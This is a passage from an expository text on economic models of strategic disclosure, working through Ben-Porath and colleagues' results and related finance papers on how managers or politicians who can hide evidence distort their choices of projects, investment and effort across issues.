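In the second version of the formula, the term (1−α)q1(1−q1) is the most the agent can gain from hiding results, as a share of its chosen project's mean. As α rises, this term falls and w rises, so the worst case always improves when the agent cares more about the true outcome.

The term contains both q1 and 1−q1 because hiding results helps the agent only if it sometimes has evidence and the observer can still believe that a silent agent has none. For an agent with positive α, the loss therefore disappears at q1 = 0, where the agent has nothing to show, and at q1 = 1, where unravelling leaves it unable to hide anything.

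Between these extremes, a higher chance of evidence can make the worst case worse. With α = 0.25, raising q1 from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers R from 0.97 to 0.83, and raising it to 1/3 lowers R to 0.75. Above 1/3, R rises again because the observer's growing distrust of silence outweighs the agent's extra opportunities to show good news.

When α = 0, by contrast, the agent's choice matters to it only when it has evidence. Making evidence rarer does not reduce the temptation to gamble, but it does make the observer less suspicious of silence, so R falls steadily towards one half as q1 falls. R then drops to 0 when q1 reaches 0. Even a one-in-a-million chance of having evidence guarantees the agent half of the first-best payoff, because it gives the agent some reason to prefer a good project.

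### How far the bound applies

R is the worst case over all lists of projects, so it does not predict how much an agent will lose with a particular list. Ben-Porath and colleagues say the size of the effect in practice is an empirical question. When the agent chooses between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 6, with α = 0 and q1 = 0.1, the agent keeps 75% of the first-best payoff, although R is 0.53.

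The loss comes near the bound only when the sure project has just the right value. With the long shot that succeeds one time in ten, and again with q1 = 0.1 and α = 0, the agent keeps only 55% of the best achievable value if the sure project yields 1.82, which is about the most it will always pass up. If the sure project yields only 1.2, the agent loses less by passing it up and keeps 83%. If it yields 3, the agent chooses it about two thirds of the time and keeps 77%.

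Ben-Porath and colleagues note that the bound stays the same even if all projects must have the same set of possible outcomes, so it does not depend on having a perfectly safe project.

The requirement that outcomes be non-negative matters more. If the lowest possible outcome is some number L instead of 0, the guarantee becomes

U ≥ R × U_FB + (1−R) × L.

R then measures how far above L the agent's payoff must be, as a share of the distance from L to the first-best payoff. If L is positive, the agent is guaranteed a larger share of the first-best payoff than R. If L is far below zero, the agent can lose much more than half of the first-best payoff.

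For example, take the case where p and q1 are both 0.01, multiply every outcome by 100 and then subtract 150. The long shot now yields 9,850 once in a hundred times and −150 otherwise, an average of −50, while the sure project yields 48. These changes do not affect the agent's incentives, so it still chooses the long shot. The agent's payoff can fall without limit as L does. A politician's policy can leave voters far worse off than they were before, although a share's value cannot fall below zero.

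The bound also assumes that no challenger can disclose and that every project is equally likely to yield evidence. Without either assumption, an agent with α = 0 can lose nearly everything.

### When caring more about the true outcome lowers the payoff

R rises with α, but the agent's payoff from a particular list of projects may not. A higher α improves the worst case partly because a different list of projects becomes the worst one. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example with three projects in which a greater concern for the true outcome can lower the payoff. They do not state q1, but their reported thresholds match q1 = ½, so the calculations here use that value.

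| Project | Good outcome | Chance of good outcome | Bad outcome | Mean | x̂ if the observer expects it | Values of α at which choosing it for certain is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 964 | 1/2 | 532 | 748 | 676 | 5/24 or more |
| F2 | 843.4 | 7/8 | 0 | 738 | 656 | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| F3 | 868.5 | 4/5 | 171 | 729 | 636 | 1/5 or less |

When α is between 5/24 and 1/3, there is also an equilibrium in which the agent randomises between F1 and a worse project. The worse project is F3 up to α = 4/15 and F2 after that. As α rises across this range, the agent's payoff in this equilibrium falls from 748 to 741 and then to 738.

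This happens because the agent must remain indifferent between F1 and F2. F1 has the higher mean, so when α rises, the agent would switch to F1 unless x̂ also changed. An agent with evidence has a bad outcome to hide half the time under F1 but only one time in eight under F2, so a fall in x̂ makes F1 less attractive relative to F2. To restore indifference, x̂ must therefore fall. But the observer lowers its estimate after silence only if it expects the agent to choose F1 less often. In equilibrium that expectation is correct, so the agent must choose F1 less often.

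At α = 4/15, the agent that mixes F1 and F2 chooses F1 30% of the time, and x̂ is about 663. At α = 0.3, it chooses F1 15% of the time, and x̂ is about 660. At α = 1/3, it no longer chooses F1.

Greater concern for the true outcome can also create a bad equilibrium. When α is just below 1/4, an agent that the observer expects to choose F2 would secretly switch to F3, whose good outcome is more impressive. F1 is then the only project the agent can choose with certainty in equilibrium. Once α reaches 1/4, F3's lower mean deters the switch, so choosing F2 also becomes an equilibrium. This reduces the lowest payoff among equilibria without randomisation from 748 to 738.

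These falls depend on which equilibrium the agent and observer reach. Choosing F1 for certain remains an equilibrium throughout the range, with a payoff of 748. The mixed equilibrium is also fragile, because if the observer came to expect F1 slightly more often, x̂ would rise, F1 would become strictly better and the agent would have a reason to choose it every time.

Ben-Porath and colleagues also claim that the payoff in the worst equilibrium falls as α rises from 1/4 to 1/3. This does not hold when q1 = ½, because choosing F2 for certain is the worst equilibrium throughout that range and its payoff is always 738. The possible losses in the example are small anyway, since even F3 has a mean only 2.5% below that of F1.

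## Will the agent prefer work that is more likely to produce evidence?

So far every project has had the same chance of producing evidence, but real projects differ in how soon and how clearly their results show. A politician can point to a finished bridge before an election, while a policy that prevents floods may have no visible results for years. Ben-Porath and colleagues allow for this in a variant of their model that gives each project F its own probability q_F of producing evidence. The variant has no challenger, and the agent still shows either the whole outcome or nothing.

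As in the benchmark, this difference does no harm under non-selective disclosure. If the observer expects project F and the agent secretly switches to G, its payoff changes from E_F(x) to

E_F(x) + [α + (1−α)q_G] × [E_G(x) − E_F(x)].

The agent therefore gains only if G has the higher mean. For example, let α = 0.3, and suppose the observer sees the outcome of a project that pays a sure 10 only 10% of the time, and the outcome of a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 6 90% of the time. If the observer expects the agent to choose the gamble, the agent gets 3 by choosing it and 3 + 0.37·7 = 5.59 by switching to the sure project.

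This calculation assumes that the observer sometimes sees nothing when the agent chooses F. If the observer always saw F's outcome, silence would be unexpected, and the observer could attribute it to the worst project on the list. That belief could keep the agent choosing F even under non-selective disclosure, but the observer would have to believe that the agent had made a choice that could only hurt the agent.

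### Two versions of the same project

When the agent decides what to show, its payoff from project F is

αE_F(x) + (1−α)x̂ + (1−α)q_F·E_F max{x − x̂, 0}.

The last term is the average amount by which the outcome exceeds x̂, multiplied by the chance that the agent can prove the outcome and by the weight on the observer's belief. This term is never negative, because the agent can hide bad evidence. A higher chance of having evidence therefore never hurts the agent as long as x̂ stays the same.

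Theorem 6 applies this to two projects with the same distribution over more than one possible outcome. The transparent project is more likely to yield evidence than the opaque one. If α is below 1, the agent does not choose the opaque project in any equilibrium, even as part of a random mix.

To prove this, suppose the agent sometimes chooses the opaque version. The two versions have the same mean and the same x̂, so their payoffs differ only in the last term. The opaque version can be a best choice only if that term is zero for both, which means that x̂ is at least as high as the project's highest outcome. The opaque version's payoff is then αE_F(x) + (1−α)x̂. Since the outcome varies, its mean is below its highest value and therefore below x̂, so the payoff is also below x̂ when α is positive.

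But the agent's equilibrium payoff is at least x̂. The payoff equals the observer's average belief, and the belief never falls below x̂ because the agent shows only outcomes that are at least x̂. Every project the agent chooses must give it the equilibrium payoff. The opaque version does not, so the agent does not choose it.

The last step fails when α = 0, although the published theorem includes that case. Suppose an agent with α = 0 chooses with equal probability between a sure 10 that never yields evidence and the opaque version of a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 2. The silence belief is 5.5, so the agent would hide even a 2. Every available project then gives the agent a payoff of 5.5, and the agent has no reason to prefer the transparent version of the gamble. The theorem does hold at α = 0 if every project has some chance of yielding evidence.

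The theorem also requires the outcome to be uncertain. If a project always yields 5 and the observer expects the agent to choose it, the observer already believes the outcome is 5, so proof doesn't change that belief.

Choosing the transparent version does no harm when the two versions are equally good. In an example with α = 0, both versions have an even chance of yielding 0 or 6, and the probability of evidence is 0.1 in the opaque version and 0.5 in the transparent one. If the observer expects the opaque version, x̂ is 2.84, and the agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 3.63 by secretly switching. Once the observer expects the transparent version, x̂ falls to 2 and the agent's payoff returns to 3.

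The loss occurs when the opaque project is better. If the transparent project stays the same, the opaque project has the higher mean once its good outcome exceeds 6. But an agent that the observer expects to choose the transparent project will stay with it until the opaque project's good outcome passes 22, so it will accept a mean of 3 even when it could have had 11. With α = 0.3, the agent switches once the opaque project's good outcome passes about 9, for a mean of 4.5.

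### How large the loss can become

An agent that accepts a payoff of 3 instead of 11 gets only 27% of the first-best payoff, below the one-half bound that holds when all projects have the same evidence probability. Theorem 7 guarantees the agent only α times the first-best payoff.

The guarantee holds because the agent can always switch to a first-best project. At worst, the agent will have no evidence and the observer will believe the outcome is 0, but the agent will still get α times the project's mean from the true outcome. So its equilibrium payoff can't be lower than that.

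Ben-Porath and colleagues use two projects to show that the payoff can be this low. In an example with α = 0.3, one project yields 10 for sure but never produces evidence, and the other is a gamble that yields 6 or 0 with equal chance and always produces evidence.

Suppose the observer expects the gamble. An agent with a 6 shows it, so silence can only mean a 0, and x̂ is 0. The agent's average payoff is 3. If it secretly switches to the sure project, it has nothing to show, and the observer takes its silence for a failed gamble. Its payoff is then

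0.3·10 + 0.7·0 = 3,

so it gains nothing by switching. Choosing the gamble is an equilibrium, and the agent keeps 30% of the first-best payoff.

Now suppose the observer expects the sure project. The observer then expects silence, and x̂ is 10. An agent that switched to the gamble would hide even a 6, since showing it would lower the observer's belief from 10 to 6. Its payoff would be 0.3·3 + 0.7·10 = 7.9, less than the 10 it gets from the sure project. Choosing the sure project is therefore also an equilibrium, and which of the two equilibria occurs depends on what the observer expects.

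At α = 0.3, the bad equilibrium is fragile, because the agent is indifferent between the projects. If the observer thought there was any chance that the agent had chosen the sure project, x̂ would rise above 0 and the agent would strictly prefer the sure project. The bad equilibrium is more robust at lower values of α. At α = 0.25, the agent stays with the gamble unless the observer thinks the chance of the sure project is more than about 7%. At α = 0, this threshold is about 43%.

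The bad equilibrium depends on the agent being able to hide an outcome of 0. If the observer always received evidence of the gamble's outcome, a lack of evidence would prove that the agent had chosen the sure project. The observer would then believe the outcome was 10, so the agent would switch to the sure project.

### Why the one-half bound fails

The proof of the one-half bound compares two projects only in cases where the agent has evidence. This comparison is valid only if both projects are equally likely to produce evidence. In the example behind Theorem 7, an agent that abandons the gamble also gives up its evidence.

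When every project is equally likely to produce evidence, the agent always has some protection. An agent that switches to a good project can usually prove its outcome if evidence is common, and the observer does not think badly of silence if evidence is rare. The agent loses both protections when evidence is common for the gamble and absent for the sure project, because the observer then thinks badly of silence and an agent with the sure project has no evidence to show.

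The table keeps α at 0.3 and varies how often the gamble on 0 or 6 yields evidence. The sure project never yields any.

| Gamble's evidence probability | x̂ if the observer expects the gamble | Highest sure outcome the agent will pass up | Share of first-best payoff kept at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.84 | 3.37 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.33 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 8.73 | 34% |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 30% |

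When all projects are equally likely to produce evidence, making evidence certain removes the distortion. But when that likelihood differs between projects, the possible loss is largest if the gamble always produces evidence. Making results easier to prove for only some projects can therefore leave the agent worse off than leaving them hard to prove for all projects.

The guarantee is stronger if the first-best project sometimes yields evidence. An agent that switches to it can show the outcome with probability q_F, so by the same one-step argument its payoff is at least a fraction α + (1−α)q_F of the first-best payoff.

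| Outcome weight α | Guarantee if all projects share one evidence probability (worst case) | First-best project never yields evidence | First-best project yields evidence 10% of the time | First-best project yields evidence half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nears 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

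In some cases, there is no better equilibrium for the agent and observer to coordinate on. One example modifies the earlier choice between a certain 4 and a lottery that yields 5 once in a thousand times and otherwise nothing. When α = 0 and both options yielded evidence with probability one half, the agent almost always chose the 4 and lost very little. If the 4 instead never yields evidence, the agent gets x̂ from the 4 and slightly more than x̂ from the lottery, whatever the observer expects, because the agent may have a 5 to show. The agent therefore always chooses the lottery, and its payoff is 0.005 instead of 4.

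A very small concern for the true outcome prevents this collapse. Once α exceeds about 1/1,600, choosing the 4 is the only equilibrium. Losses this large occur only if the agent cares about almost nothing except the observer's belief, whereas the 30% example holds for an agent that gives the true outcome substantial weight.

### Investing in order to have something to show

Wen (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Investment*, considered an extreme difference between projects, in which a firm can disclose only if it invests. Guttman and Meng (2021), in *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency*, explain that the cash flow from a new investment is correlated with the firm's ongoing activities, and that the firm can disclose information about that cash flow if and only if it makes the investment. According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, the firm may then make unprofitable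 investments to gain the opportunity to disclose.

They see this as a different effect from the incentives in their main model, but the choice not to invest can be treated as a project that never yields evidence. Suppose a firm's existing business is worth 8 or 12 with equal probability, and the manager can't prove which. A small investment would lose 0.5 for certain, but its results would prove how the whole firm is doing. Investors don't see whether she invests.

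If investors expect no investment, they value a silent firm at 10. A manager with α = 0 who secretly invests can show 11.5 half the time and stay silent otherwise, for an average share price of 10.75, so she invests. Once investors expect this, they value a silent firm at 7.5, and the average share price falls to 9.5. The manager would be better off if she had never had the option to invest. But if she stopped investing, she would have no proof to show, and investors would value her firm at 7.5.

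Investing is an equilibrium for any α up to 0.8. Not investing is an equilibrium only when α is at least 0.6, so a manager who gives the true value slightly more than half the weight will still waste the money. The investment loses only 5% of the firm's average value, so even that much weight does not prevent it.

Delaney and Thijssen (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Disclosure on a Firm's Investment Policy*, built a related model in which the manager decides when to invest. His pay depends on the share price, and he gains the option to disclose the return only after investing. While he waits, he receives imperfect signals about how the market would react to the disclosure. Compared with a manager who maximises profit, he invests too early if he expects good reactions to move the price much more than bad ones, and too late in the opposite case. He may even make an investment with a negative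 net present value if the possible price rise is large enough and the signals are uninformative.

Delaney and Thijssen consider both investments that the market sees and investments that it does not. To isolate how disclosure itself affects the timing, they assume that silence about a hidden investment has no effect on the share price. Under that assumption, a manager can profit from selective disclosure, as the manager in the previous example does while investors still value a silent firm at 10. The example also shows that wasteful investment can continue after investors become suspicious of silence, although the manager no longer profits from it.

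### Paying for evidence

Sometimes the agent can make evidence more likely without changing the project, for example by ordering more measurements. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that if this costs nothing, the agent will raise the probability of evidence to 1. It does so to commit itself to revealing the outcome if the observer can see this step, and to be able to show good news if the observer can't. In both cases, unravelling follows and the agent chooses the first-best project. The preference for evidence is therefore harmless when evidence is free and available for every project.

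Costly measurement can be pure waste when it is hidden from the observer. Suppose the agent again takes the gamble on 0 or 6, with α = 0, and the observer expects an evidence probability of 0.5. The agent can secretly raise this probability to 0.6 at a cost of 0.1, and does so because the extra evidence is worth 0.2 to it. The observer comes to expect this and lowers x̂ from 2 to 1.71. The agent's average payoff is now 2.9 instead of 3, but it continues because stopping would save 0.1 and lose about 0.21.

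Information often helps the person who gathers it make better decisions. Guttman and Meng include this benefit in their model, where a manager who learns how productive a project is can adjust how much she invests in it. She can also hide bad news, and the market then prices her firm as if she might have learned nothing. Because she can hide bad news, she spends more on information than is efficient, whichever project she has chosen.

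She also spends more on information if she has chosen the riskier of two projects, because an uninformed decision about how much to invest is more costly there and the option to hide bad news is more valuable. Guttman and Meng also find that a manager who is more likely to be informed is more likely to choose the riskier project, so her preferences for evidence and for risk can reinforce each other.

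## What happens when only some parts of the result can be shown?

A political leader's choices may affect both the economy and foreign affairs, and at election time she may be able to prove how one has turned out but not the other. Ben-Porath and colleagues study this case in another variant of their model, in which each project affects two issues. Each issue independently succeeds, which is worth 1, or fails, which is worth 0, so the total outcome is 0, 1 or 2. A pair of success chances, such as (0.7, 0.3), describes each project.

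The agent obtains proof of the result on each issue with probability q, regardless of the result or the project it chose. Proof on one issue does not make proof on the other more likely. There is no challenger, and the agent can show one result and withhold the other.

### Why silence costs more on the harder issue

Suppose the agent shows every success it can prove and hides every failure. The observer then sees nothing about an issue in two cases. Either the issue failed, which has probability 1−f if f is the chance of success, or it succeeded and the agent has no proof, which has probability f(1−q). The silence belief for that issue is the share of these cases in which it succeeded:

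x̂ = f(1−q) / [(1−f) + f(1−q)] = f(1−q)/(1−qf).

With q = ½, the formula gives these values:

| Chance of success f | Silence belief x̂ | Gain in belief from proving a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

When the agent shows no result on an issue, the observer mostly assumes the agent lacked proof if the issue was likely to succeed, but takes the silence as a sign of failure if it was likely to fail. Proof of success is therefore worth much more to the agent on an issue that was likely to fail.

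While the observer's beliefs stay fixed, raising the chance of success on an issue by a small amount adds

α + (1−α)q(1−x̂)

times that amount to the agent's payoff. A success is worth exactly 1 on either issue, but this expression is larger for the issue with the lower x̂. The agent therefore puts too much weight on the harder issue.

### Swinging for the hard success

Let α = 0 and q = ½, and let the agent choose between projects (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3). Both yield one success on average. If the observer expects (0.9, 0.1), an agent that secretly switches to (0.7, 0.3) raises its payoff from 1 to about 1.08. It fails more often on the first issue, but the observer thinks nearly as well of an agent that stays silent there as of one that proves success. If the observer expects (0.7, 0.3), switching the other way lowers the payoff from 1 to 0.96. The agent therefore chooses (0.7, 0.3).

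Ben-Porath and colleagues call this "hitting for the fences", after baseball batters who swing for a home run. It does no harm here because the projects are equally good. But the agent would make the same choice if the alternative were (1.0, 0.1), which yields 1.1 successes on average.

Suppose the observer expects the agent to succeed with probability 0.7 on the first issue and 0.3 on the second. An agent that switches to (1.0, 0.1) is sure to succeed on the first issue but can prove it only half the time, so the observer's belief about that issue averages 0.77. The belief about the second issue averages 0.22, for a total of 0.99. This is slightly less than the 1 that the agent gets by staying at (0.7, 0.3).

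If the observer instead expects (1.0, 0.1), it is sure that the first issue succeeded, even without proof. An agent that switches to (0.7, 0.3) can then hide a failure on the first issue and keep full credit for that issue. The switch also triples its chance of showing a success on the second issue, and its payoff rises from 1.1 to 1.19. So the better project can't be an equilibrium choice, and the agent ends up with 91% of the first-best payoff.

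The problem is smaller if the agent cares somewhat about the true outcome. In this example, the agent always chooses the worse project when α is below about 12%, always chooses the better one when α is at least about 49%, and randomises in between.

The size of the bias also depends on q. If α = 0, q = ½ and the observer expects the agent to choose (0.7, 0.3), the agent would give up about 1.8 percentage points of success on the easier issue to gain one point on the harder issue. This rate approaches 2.3 as q falls towards 0. It approaches 1 as q rises towards 1, because the observer then treats silence on either issue as failure and the agent has no reason to favour the harder one.

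### The general result

Theorem 8 covers two projects, F and G, with the same average number of successes, for any α below 1 and any q strictly between 0 and 1. F's chances of success on the first and second issues are f1 and f2, and G's are g1 and g2. F has the better chance on the first issue and G on the second.

- If f1 > g1 ≥ g2 > f2, the second issue is never the easier one, and the agent chooses G.
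- If g2 > f2 ≥ f1 > g1, the first issue is never the easier one, and the agent chooses F.
- If each project does better on its own strong issue, so that f1 > f2 and g2 > g1, the agent randomises.

The proof compares what the observer believes about each issue when the agent shows no result on it. G's chances of success on the two issues add up to the same total as the alternative's, so G's lower chance on the first issue is offset by an equally higher chance on the second. The agent therefore prefers G exactly when the observer thinks worse of silence on the second issue than on the first. If the observer expects G, this happens when G is less likely to succeed on the second issue than on the first.

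The theorem applies only to what Ben-Porath and colleagues call natural equilibria, in which the agent shows every success it can prove and no failures. Other equilibria can exist. Suppose success is very likely on both issues and evidence is rare, so an observer who sees nothing expects nearly two successes. This observer might take a single proven success as a sign that the agent is hiding a failure on the other issue. Showing one success would then lower the observer's estimate to one success, so the agent would hide it, and the observer would never see anything that contradicted its suspicion.

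The choice between success probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) on two issues illustrates the mixed case. If the observer expects (0.8, 0.2), it thinks less of an agent who is silent on the second issue, so the agent wants to switch to (0.4, 0.6). If the observer expects (0.4, 0.6), silence on the first issue hurts its opinion of the agent more, so the agent wants to switch back. In the published solution, the agent chooses (0.8, 0.2) a quarter of the time. Each issue then succeeds half the time overall, and silence on either one lowers the observer's opinion by the same amount.

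This solution treats the observer's beliefs about the two issues separately. But when the agent randomises, a success on the first issue is evidence that the agent chose (0.8, 0.2), which makes success on the second issue less likely. If the observer takes this into account and q = ½, the agent chooses (0.8, 0.2) about 23% of the time instead of 25%. Equilibria in which the agent chooses one project for certain are not affected, because the observer already knows the choice.

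### How this differs from a taste for risk

The agent's preference for the harder issue looks like the taste for risk in Theorem 1. In the first example, both lead to the same choice because the project that does better on the harder issue is also the riskier one. With (0.7, 0.3), the agent succeeds on both issues 21% of the time and fails on both 21% of the time. With (0.9, 0.1), each happens only 9% of the time.

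Theorem 9 gives the general rule for two projects with the same average total. The printed statement has its indices mixed up, but the appendix proof shows that F is strongly riskier than G exactly when f1f2 is greater than g1g2. The product f1f2 is the chance of two successes, and the chance of two failures is 1 − (f1+f2) + f1f2. So when the totals are equal, the project with the higher chance of two successes also has the higher chance of two failures. For a given total, the product is larger when the two success chances are closer together.

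If one issue is harder under both projects, the project that does better on it has the closer pair of chances, so the two theorems agree. They can disagree when the harder issue differs between the projects, as with (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). The second is strongly riskier, with a 24% chance of two successes against 16%. By Theorem 1, an agent that could only show or hide the total would never choose (0.8, 0.2), but one that can show the issues separately sometimes does.

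### When one part is easier to see than another

In the two-issue model, an agent that cannot choose what to disclose again picks the first-best project, provided the observer is equally likely to see each issue. If one issue is more visible, the agent can choose a worse project even when it cannot withhold anything.

Suppose the observer sees the result on the first issue 80% of the time and on the second 20% of the time, whether the result is good or bad. For an agent with α = 0, the part of the payoff that depends on its choice is 0.8 times the chance of success on the first issue plus 0.2 times the chance of success on the second. This is 0.42 for the project (0.5, 0.1) and 0.40 for (0.3, 0.8). The agent therefore chooses (0.5, 0.1), which yields 0.6 successes on average, although (0.3, 0.8) would yield 1.1.

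In the earlier benchmark, the observer saw either the whole outcome or nothing. An observer who sees mostly one part of it can think more highly of a project that does worse overall.

### Earnings that investors can see and investments that they cannot

*The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2016) studies a case where one part of the result cannot be shown. It distinguishes hard information, which is quantitative and verifiable, from soft information, which a firm cannot credibly disclose. Quarterly earnings are hard information, while the long-run value of well-trained staff or satisfied customers is soft until the profits arrive.

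Their model has four players. A manager who owns a firm sells part of it to an investor to raise money. The investor may later have to sell some shares for cash. A speculator, such as a hedge fund, knows what the firm is worth and trades on that knowledge. A market maker, who sees only the combined orders and any earnings report, sets the share price at the expected value of the firm.

Before raising the money, the manager commits to a probability of reporting informative earnings. The firm then turns out to be high or low quality with equal probability, and neither the investor nor the market maker learns which. A low-quality firm always has low earnings, and its manager has no choice to make. The manager of a high-quality firm chooses what share λ of the new money to put into a valuable long-term investment, and the rest earns nothing extra. Investing more raises the firm's final value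 but also raises the chance of low earnings, which is λ². For example, spending on staff training counts as a cost immediately, and outsiders cannot easily tell it apart from the losses of a poorly run firm.

The manager cares about both the share price and the final value, as in the project model. The final value has weight α and the price has weight 1−α.

Suppose that α is one third and a low-quality firm is worth 20. A high-quality firm is worth 30 if it invests nothing and 40 if it invests fully. The firm always reports its earnings, and the market expects a high-quality firm to invest fully.

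If the manager of a high-quality firm invests fully, earnings are certain to be low. The market then thinks high and low quality are equally likely. Half the time, the speculator's buying reveals the firm's quality, and the price is 40. The other half of the time, the investor's forced sale cancels out the speculator's purchase, and the price is 30, so the average price is 35.

If the manager secretly invests half, earnings are low only a quarter of the time. The average price rises to 38.75, even though the firm's final value falls from 40 to 35. The manager's payoff rises from 36.7 to 37.5, so full investment is not an equilibrium.

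Once the market expects this cut, it treats low earnings as stronger evidence of low quality, because a high-quality firm that invests less rarely has low earnings. The manager then has more reason to avoid low earnings, so she cuts investment further. In equilibrium, she invests only 41% of the money, and the market sees just a 15% chance that a firm with low earnings is of high quality.

To find the equilibrium in general, let s be the probability that the firm reports its earnings, D the difference in value between the two kinds of firm before any investment, and I the value that full investment adds. If the manager invests only part of the money, her choice satisfies

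αI = (1−α) × s × λ(D + λI)/(1+λ²).

The left-hand side is what slightly more investment adds to her payoff through the final value. The right-hand side is what it costs her through the share price, because low earnings become more likely. A higher s raises only the cost. The manager therefore invests fully only as long as s is no higher than

[2α/(1−α)] × I/(D + I),

and invests less and less beyond that point. In the example, this threshold is one half.

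| Probability of reporting earnings | Share of the money invested | Final value of a high-quality firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 100% | 40 |
| 0.6 | 74% | 37.4 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 35.6 |
| 1 | 41% | 34.1 |

An earlier version of the paper, *The Real Costs of Disclosure* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2013), also varied how often the investor has to trade. The manager invests more when forced trades are rare, because the speculator's orders then usually reveal the firm's quality, so a poor earnings report does less harm.

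### Why the manager distorts without hiding anything

The distortion in this model arises because the market uses earnings to infer the firm's hidden quality. It does not come from selective disclosure, since the firm reports low earnings just as readily as high earnings. If everyone knew the firm was of high quality, low earnings would not change the price, and the manager would have no reason to avoid them.

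In the project model, the evidence proves the outcome itself, so non-selective disclosure gives the agent no reason to choose a worse project. In the model of Edmans and colleagues, earnings are only a clue to the firm's value, and the manager can raise them in ways that lower that value. If the manager could prove the firm's long-run value directly, they would do so and invest fully, because the share price would then equal that value.

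This also explains why reporting less can help. If earnings were never reported, the price would not depend on them and the manager would again invest fully. But the investor would lose more to the better-informed speculator when forced to sell, and would demand a larger stake in the firm to compensate. In the example, the manager does best to commit to reporting earnings half the time, however many shares the investor may have to sell.

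Holding back some information is best only for managers with middling investment opportunities. A manager with poor opportunities reports fully because she has little to gain from investing, and one with very good opportunities does so because she would invest all the money anyway. Edmans and colleagues mention Google, which announced when it went public that it would not issue earnings forecasts because they would encourage short-term thinking.

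But a manager who promises to report only half the time may not keep the promise. If she learns that earnings are high, she will want to report them. Unravelling then leads her to report every time. Her reports reveal earnings but not the firm's long-run value, so investment in the example falls to 41%.

### Shifting resources to the division that investors will see

Einhorn and Ziv (2007), in *Unbalanced Information and the Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure*, study a manager who can withhold partial evidence of her firm's performance. She divides a limited resource, such as staff or equipment, between two divisions, and investors don't see the split. She can also pay for a measure of the firm's performance that arrives later. The measure helps her improve production, and she can show it to investors or keep it to herself. Investors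 don't know what it costs her, so if she shows nothing, they can't be sure she has it.

The measure is noisy and gives more weight to the first division's cash flow than to the second's. Accounting figures often have this imbalance, for example when one division does more research and the accounts treat research spending differently from other investment. A manager who expects to receive the measure moves resources towards the first division, because this raises the figure she may later show. A manager who does not expect to receive it divides the resources efficiently, because she has no figure to show.

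In a numerical example, the manager puts a weight of 0.4 on cash flow and 0.6 on the share price. The firm's expected output is 138.6 if she lacks the measure and 149.2 if she has it and divides the resource efficiently. When the measure gives the second division only a fifth of the weight of the first, output with the measure falls to 137.4, slightly less than without it. The production figures imply that she gives the first division about 90% of the resource, although the efficient share is about 44%.

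Showing the measure has a drawback even when its content is good, because investors learn that the manager had it and so must have skewed the resources. She would always buy and show a balanced measure. She buys the unbalanced one 42% of the time and shows it in 48% of those cases, so investors see it only about 20% of the time. The average loss from skewed production and failing to buy useful information is about 7, or 5% of the best achievable output.

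In this model, the manager misallocates the resource because she expects investors to see a measure that gives one division more weight than the other, not because she can withhold it. Einhorn and Ziv find that for a given chance of having the measure, the misallocation grows as disclosure becomes more likely, and is largest when disclosure is certain. If the manager could never show the measure, she would divide the resource efficiently.

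## What changes when an opponent can also reveal the result?

So far, nobody else could reveal a result that the agent hid. But an incumbent politician usually has a rival who would like to publicise her failures. Inside a firm, a division head running a prestigious project may have a rival in another division who hopes to take over the project and knows it is going badly.

Ben-Porath and colleagues call this opponent the challenger. The challenger has evidence of the outcome with probability q2, under the same rules as the agent, and wants the observer's belief to be as low as possible. A challenger such as a rival politician may also want the policy to succeed, but this does not affect what she shows, because she cannot change the outcome. The agent and the challenger decide at the same time what to show, and neither knows whether the other has evidence.

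### When only the challenger has evidence

Suppose first that the agent never has evidence (q1 = 0). The challenger shows any outcome below x̂ and hides any outcome above it. When it has evidence, the observer's belief is therefore the smaller of x and x̂, and the agent's expected payoff is

αE_F(x) + (1−α)[(1−q2)x̂ + q2E_F min{x, x̂}].

Silence is now good news, because the challenger may be hiding a success. The silence belief is never below the project's mean.

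In the first risk-taking example, the agent gave up a certain 4 for an even chance of 0 or 6. With only a challenger, the agent can make the opposite mistake and avoid a gamble that has a higher mean than the safe option. Suppose the gamble yields 0 or 10 with equal chance, for a mean of 5, and let α = 0 and q2 = ½. If the observer expects the gamble, x̂, the observer's estimate when nothing is revealed, is 6.67. An agent that secretly switches to the certain 4 is credited with 4 when the challenger reveals the result, which happens half the time, and with 6.67 otherwise. Its average is 5.33, more than the 5 it would average with the gamble, so the gamble is not an equilibrium choice.

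If the observer expects the agent to take the certain 4, switching to the gamble lowers the agent's payoff to 3, because the challenger shows a 0 when it can and nobody shows a 10. The agent therefore always takes the certain 4, even though the gamble is worth more.

Some concern for the true outcome helps, but when α is between ¼ and ½, either choice is an equilibrium. An observer who expects the gamble interprets silence more favourably, which makes the gamble more attractive to the agent. When only the agent could disclose, expecting the gamble made it less attractive, so the agent sometimes had to randomise.

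### Why the agent becomes too cautious

An extra unit of outcome adds α + (1−α)q2 to the agent's payoff below x̂ but only α above it, because the challenger will hide any improvement above x̂. The payoff is therefore concave, and the agent dislikes risk. The challenger now has the option to hide results, and the agent wants to minimize that option's value.

To prove this, we can use the fact that the smaller and the larger of two numbers add up to their sum:

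min{x, x̂} + max{x, x̂} = x + x̂.

The expected value of max{x, x̂} is E_F(x) + S_F(x̂), where S_F(x̂) is again the average shortfall below x̂. The expected value of min{x, x̂} is therefore x̂ − S_F(x̂), and the agent's payoff becomes

αE_F(x) + (1−α)x̂ − (1−α)q2S_F(x̂).

When only the agent could disclose, the shortfall was a bonus. Here it is a penalty.

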